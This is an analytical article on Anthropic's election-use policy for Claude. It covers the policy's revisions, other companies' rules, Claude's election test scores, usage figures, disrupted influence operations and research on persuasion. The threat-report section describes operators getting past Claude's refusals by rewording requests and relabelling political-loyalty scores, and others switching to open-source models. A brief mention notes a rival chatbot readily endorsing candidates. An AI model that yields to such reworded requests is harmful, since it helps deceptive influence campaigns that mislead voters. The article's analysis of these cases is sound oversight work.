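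Journalists disagreed about the direction of the new election rules. In October 2026, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026), an Engadget article mainly about the treatment of AI models, ran under a line saying that Anthropic was "tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms". A month later, Rijo told marketers that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalised targeting. Both descriptions are partly right, because Anthropic tightened the rules on impersonation and hidden sponsors but dropped the one on targeting. Engadget's "ahead of the midterms" is true only of the announcement, since the rules took effect after the vote. Rijo concluded that the policy now focuses more on deception and less on particular business models.

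### A dispute over government exceptions

A sharper argument took place on an online forum during Anthropic's conflict with the US Department of War over military uses of Claude. One participant suggested that Anthropic supported disinformation campaigns, and another replied by quoting in full the eight political bans in the 2025 policy.

The critic replied that these bans don't show what Anthropic allows in confidential government contracts. Anthropic's reported "red lines" in the conflict were mass domestic surveillance and final targeting decisions made without a human. Disinformation was not among them, so the critic inferred that Anthropic might give way on it. The reply was that a company can refuse something without calling it a red line. Anthropic also says on its exceptions page that the ban on disinformation campaigns still applies to the agencies described there. The critic then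 pointed out that the passage begins with "For example", so it describes one arrangement and doesn't limit the others.

The critic is right that Anthropic's general clause on government contracts names no prohibition that those contracts must keep. But this is only a gap in the public text, and the critic had no evidence that Anthropic had ever agreed to a disinformation exception.

### What other companies allow campaigns to do

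*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' election plans in June 2026. Bernard noted that OpenAI's formal policy banned "any use for ... political campaigning", while its election statement prohibited only "scaled campaign messaging" and seemed to allow other campaign work.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, explicitly allows campaigns to use OpenAI's tools for "responsible, human-directed work", such as internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation and compliance. Campaigns may not create or distribute scaled messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and OpenAI accepts no political advertisements. OpenAI's separate page on campaigning also defines the ban by scale, so the narrower reading is probably right.

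Anthropic and OpenAI now have different rules for personalized campaign messages. If a campaign wants 50,000 letters, each adapted to the voter who receives it, Anthropic allows this as long as the letters are honest and the data was properly obtained, whereas OpenAI prohibits it even if every word is true. OpenAI's rule has its own difficulty, because its statement doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", and a single speech drafted in ChatGPT can reach millions of people.

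The other companies had published less:

- Google's election page covered deceptive advertising and YouTube misinformation, but Bernard found no discussion there of how Google prevents people from making deceptive content with Gemini, its AI model.
- Meta bans the creation or promotion of disinformation with its Llama models. Its election statement did not describe safeguards for Llama or for its Meta AI assistant.
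- Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, prohibits use for political campaigns.
- xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had no clear election policy, and Bernard relayed a report in the San Francisco Standard that its chatbot would readily endorse candidates.

A campaign that one company turns away can therefore try another, which limits what any single company's ban achieves.

### How Claude performed in Anthropic's election tests

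Anthropic's April 2026 tests give some idea of how well Claude follows the political rules. In one test, Claude was supposed to decline 300 harmful requests and help with 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 99.8% of cases, which is one mistake in 600 if Anthropic ran each prompt once.

Anthropic now counts campaign content as legitimate, so refusing to write a stump speech was an error in 2026 but would have followed the policy in 2024. Scores from before and after the 2025 revision therefore measure different things. The published score also combines two kinds of mistake, helping with something harmful and turning away a legitimate user, so readers can't tell which one Sonnet made.

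The models did less well in simulated influence operations, where a coordinated group uses fake personas or fabricated content to sway opinion. Anthropic simulated longer conversations that proceeded step by step, as a real operator might. Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. These conversations are harder to judge than single requests because each step can look like ordinary marketing work. The failure rates do not measure how often real operators succeed. Anthropic adds monitoring and standing instructions when it deploys the models, but an operator who fails can try again with different wording.

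Anthropic also tested for the first time whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable model, completed more than half the tasks. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a web page that reproduces part of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview, describes two scenarios with 70 success criteria and lists managing fake personas and networks among the things the model could not do effectively by itself. Anthropic concluded in April that the models still needed substantial human direction, but newer models can probably do more.

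### What the usage figures can and cannot show

Anthropic chose the prompts used in the tests. To learn what users actually ask, it analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in autumn 2026. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations, and about 0.002% contained violations of the election rules.

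If that last percentage applied to the whole sample, it would amount to five conversations. A count this small is imprecise, and another week could easily have produced two or ten. The percentage is also small partly because most people use Claude for things other than elections. Among election conversations alone, the rate is roughly one in 250, which is still low but less negligible.

Election-related use of Claude rose sharply as the vote approached. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that users get information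 from Claude, not recommendations, but it also relied on data from Anthropic. Anthropic's own review states that misuse "remained rare".

A low violation rate does not necessarily mean little harm, because Anthropic writes the rules, decides what counts as a violation and does the counting. It can lower the rate by allowing more uses, and it loosened the rules for honest lobbying in 2025 and for tailored campaign mail in 2026.

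Anthropic says it made its counts with Anthropic Insights, a tool that has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each one. Claude can recognise a request for a fabricated endorsement this way, but it is much less likely to notice deception that happens after the conversation, such as publishing the text under false names. Nobody outside the company can tell how many such cases it missed.

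The US figures also cover only the consumer app. They exclude requests that developers send to Claude through their own software and most of the foreign operations that Anthropic has uncovered.

### Influence operations that Anthropic uncovered

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report of September 2026, describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Five of the nine cases show the range:

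| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Reach | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian election platform, linked to an Istanbul technology company | Targeting voters, running about 1,000 fake X accounts, rewriting stories for a fake news site | Two | Internal detection |
| News network run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites | Two | Internal investigation |
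| Kenyan political posts by a single operator | Batches of 50 posts meant to look spontaneous | One | Tip from OpenAI |
| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League | Invented headlines and stories, using 29 Claude accounts in rotation | Three | Internal investigation |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts for a radio station, forged government documents | Four | Tip from researchers at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner |

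The share of conversations is a poor measure of harm because a single Claude account supplied the whole French network, and an operation of that size barely changes the percentage. The number of articles is also a poor measure, since most of them drew little visible response from real readers. State broadcasters, which already had listeners before they used Claude, had the widest genuine audiences.

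The Malaysian platform is the most relevant case for the targeting ban. Its operators used census data and millions of voter records to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also ran fake accounts and invented allegations against an opposition politician. Anthropic could therefore have banned them without any rule on targeting, and its 2026 text still prohibits what they did. A ban on targeting makes a difference only for a campaign that uses voter data honestly and under its own name, and the threat report includes no such case.

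Some operators got around Claude's refusals by changing their wording. In Malaysia, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, and the operator then negotiated milder language. In the Central African Republic, the operator was scoring radio staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed this out, he gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. These exchanges resemble the simulated conversations in which Sonnet and Opus did worst.

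Two of the nine investigations began with outside tips, so Anthropic's own detection misses some operations, or at least doesn't catch them early. The company usually cannot follow content after it leaves Claude and relies on public reporting and other platforms to learn what happens to it. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and states that they "aren't typical misuse", so nobody can use them to estimate how common such operations are.

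Banning an account may not end an influence operation either, because its operators could switch to open-source models, which they can run without Anthropic's permission. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that some surveillance operators made this switch after Claude's safeguards caused too much friction.

### Missing evidence on the high-risk rules

Nothing comparable exists for the rules on human review and disclosure. The September report covers seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and weapons, but none concerns a business that skipped a required review.

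Such a breach is also much harder to detect. Anthropic's systems may record that an employer asked Claude to rank 400 applicants, but what the recruiter does next happens outside the conversation. Anthropic would normally need a complaint or an audit to find out whether the recruiter read the list properly or told the rejected applicants about the AI, and an applicant who was never told is unlikely to complain. So there is no good evidence on whether the 2025 clarification led businesses to review fewer decisions.

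### Whether personalised messages persuade more

The case for a targeting ban depends partly on whether tailored messages persuade more people than ordinary ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, suggests that tailoring adds little. It reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. It was published in July 2025, a month before Anthropic announced its ban on targeting.

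The team compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. Post-training (further training of a finished model) raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions in the prompt raised it by up to 27%. Both figures are relative. If a basic chatbot moved opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% gain would raise that to about 15 points. Personalisation and larger models contributed less.

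*Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on the long-term effects of personalised AI, explains that the researchers adapted arguments to a participant's demographic data or starting opinion, through instructions and two kinds of training. The effect was small compared with that of the other methods.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews other experiments on personalised chatbots and describes their findings as conflicting. In three experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots adapted their answers to participants' stated political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. That advantage apparently disappeared in a fourth experiment, which added a control group without personalised answers. In another study, however, a personalised version of GPT-4 persuaded people more successfully than human opponents did. The review suggests that the results may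 differ because some researchers based the personalisation on preferences and others on age, sex or similar data.

The sceptical results deserve more weight because they come from studies with a control group. Without one, a researcher can mistake a chatbot's general persuasiveness for an effect of tailoring. Comparing a personalised model with a human has a similar weakness, because the model may have won partly through speed or knowledge. The best current estimate is that tailoring an argument helps a little, and that the 2025 ban therefore prevented little persuasion.

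The study by Hackenburg and colleagues offers more support for the rules against deception. They checked 466,769 claims made by the models and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A campaign that instructs Claude to be as convincing as possible may therefore violate the policy by spreading false claims it never asked for. But the policy doesn't restrict the persuasive instructions themselves, so a campaign that checks its facts may use them.

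These experiments also leave out much of what campaigns do with voter data. Participants in the large study talked with a chatbot, whereas a voter may glance at a leaflet for ten seconds. The researchers varied what people read, but a campaign also chooses whom to contact, for example by reminding only its likely supporters to vote. Such choices could affect an election even if a tailored argument is no more convincing than a general one.
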